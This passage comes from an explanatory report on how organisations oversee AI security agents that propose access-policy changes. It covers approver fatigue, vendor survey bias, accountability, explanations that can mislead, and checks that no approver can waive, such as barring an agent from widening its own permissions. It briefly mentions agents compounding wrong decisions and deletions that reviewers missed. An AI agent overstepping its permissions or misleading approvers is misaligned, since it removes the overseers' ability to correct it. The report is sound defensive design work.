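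Illumio, Salt Security, Arkose Labs and Trellix all sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about losing control. This probably influenced which questions they asked and which answers they publicised, though it doesn't make their figures false. Illumio's main advice is to limit what agents can reach, which is what its products do. The advice also has independent support, because a narrower token would have protected PocketOS's database.

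Survey results also differ on whether organisations are relaxing their approval rules. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports VentureBeat's own research among organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56 per cent allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75 per cent in July. Company policy rarely changes that much in a month, so part of the fall may reflect who answered. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a larger survey of 3,600 decision-makers, in which more than half said their AI could act on its own and 87 per cent saw a gap in approval and control.

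### Whether approvers notice bad changes

Because surveys like these record only what managers say they allow and believe, they cannot show how often approvers accept requests without reading them or fail to notice harmful ones.

Microsoft announced that its agent found an average of 26 policy gaps per customer per month, and that 73 per cent of customers using it had made meaningful security improvements. The announcement does not include the number of suggestions that administrators rejected, or the number they approved and later reversed. Even a high approval rate would be hard to interpret, because it could come from good suggestions or from careless approvers.

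Earlier incidents show that people who look at a change can still miss the problem. Atlassian's reviewers and Grigorev each let a deletion go ahead without clearly understanding what it would remove. We know of these cases because the review failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often reviews fail.

The number of requests matters even if the approver stays equally attentive throughout. Suppose, using rates invented for illustration, that one request in a hundred would cause a lockout and the approver catches nine out of ten of these.

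| Requests | Harmful requests per year | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| 26 a month | About 3 | About one every three years |
| 100 every working day | About 250 | About 25 a year |

Reviewing a hundred requests at five minutes each would take more than eight hours, so in practice the approver would skim and probably catch fewer. A second approver would reduce the 25 to two or three if the two people made unrelated mistakes, but they would read the same summary, so they would often miss the same things. Better knowledge of which actions are reversible might not reduce the number of requests, since Waghmare and Sufi's gate requested about as many approvals as a rule of asking before every write.

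An organisation can test its own approvers by having staff occasionally add a bad change to the queue, such as a policy without the emergency exclusions, and count how often somebody approves it. Staff can then compare the approval rates in quiet and busy weeks. A gate must stop the planted change from taking effect if somebody approves it.

### What an approver adds

A solver tests only the conditions somebody has given it. An administrator may know that the firm has enrolled only the sales team's laptops, that a supplier's staff sign in from abroad, or that payroll runs tomorrow. Any of these facts can make a policy a bad idea even if it satisfies every written condition.

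Unlike a program, a human approver can also be held accountable for the decision. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that the organisation that switched an agent on is responsible for what it does, and that the business leader who approved its use should be responsible for the outcome. Nandakumara added that financial regulators in the UK and Australia expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes.

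This accountability means little unless the approver had the time and information to refuse and the log identifies them. According to Microsoft's overview, the audit log links the agent's actions to whichever user or agent identity enabled it. In an older installation, that identity may belong to an employee who switched the agent on months ago and never saw the change. The firm should therefore record who approved each change and the exact text they approved.

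### Speed and persuasive explanations

Attackers may not leave time for approval. Microsoft (2026) compared a phishing campaign that took about fourteen days with similar recent activity that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. If the approver is asleep, or if staff take the 15 hours that Trellix reported, such an attack is over before anyone responds. Both companies sell automated defences, but it is plausible that some attacks move faster than people can respond.

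Microsoft's approach is to have people approve only "critical actions". Someone other than the agent has to decide which actions are critical. An agent could safely suspend an ordinary employee's account immediately if an automated check had first confirmed that the emergency accounts would still work. Such checks usually take well under a second, so the need for speed is a reason to replace some approvals with checks, but not to act without either.

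Explanations can mislead an approver more subtly. Microsoft introduced plain-language explanations of its agent's decisions "to build trust". A clear explanation helps when the suggestion is right, but when the model has misunderstood a policy, its explanation will probably repeat the misunderstanding and may be just as clear. In experiments by Vatsa and colleagues, most reasoning models did only somewhat better than guessing at predicting which requests a policy would allow. An approver should therefore see the changed settings, and any counterexample a solver has found, before the agent's explanation.

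Reviewers who check one step at a time may also miss errors that build on each other. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. Each later step may look reasonable to a reviewer who has accepted the first.

### Which changes need a check that no approver can waive

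One person's approval is enough when judging the change takes knowledge that the system lacks and people could still correct a mistake afterwards. If a mistake would remove the means of correcting it, the change needs a safeguard beyond that approval, because the approver would be locked out too.

| Change the agent proposes | Approval | Check that no single approver can waive |
|---|---|---|
| Add a new office's network | One administrator, or none if the action is on a fixed list | The emergency accounts can still sign in and edit policies |
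| Require managed devices for the sales team | One administrator, after a period in report-only mode | The same |
| Remove an administrator's unused permission | One administrator who knows that person's work | Enough people can still carry out each repair |
| Drop the emergency accounts from the exclusions | No approval is sufficient if the accounts would stop working | The emergency accounts can still sign in and edit policies |
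| Permanently delete a policy, a log or a backup | Two people | The waiting period has ended |
| Widen the agent's own permissions | People make this change themselves | The agent's account cannot make it |

The check should run before the approval, so that approvers see fewer requests and can concentrate on whether the change makes sense for the business. It has to run again when the system applies the change, because somebody may have replaced an emergency account or edited the same policy in the meantime. Microsoft, for example, lets administrators postpone a suggestion for 14 days.

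In December, Microsoft announced a preview feature that prevents critical objects from being permanently deleted for seven days after they are soft-deleted. This gives an administrator who approves a bad deletion a week to notice the mistake and restore the object. A firm using the feature should ensure that neither the agent nor any single approver can change the setting that controls it.

The check should be possible to change, because the firm will someday replace its emergency accounts or find that a condition is wrong. The named group that may suspend a condition should also be the one that edits it, as a separate, logged change. An approver with a full queue and an urgent ticket then cannot skip the check and has to ask a colleague who is not in the same hurry.
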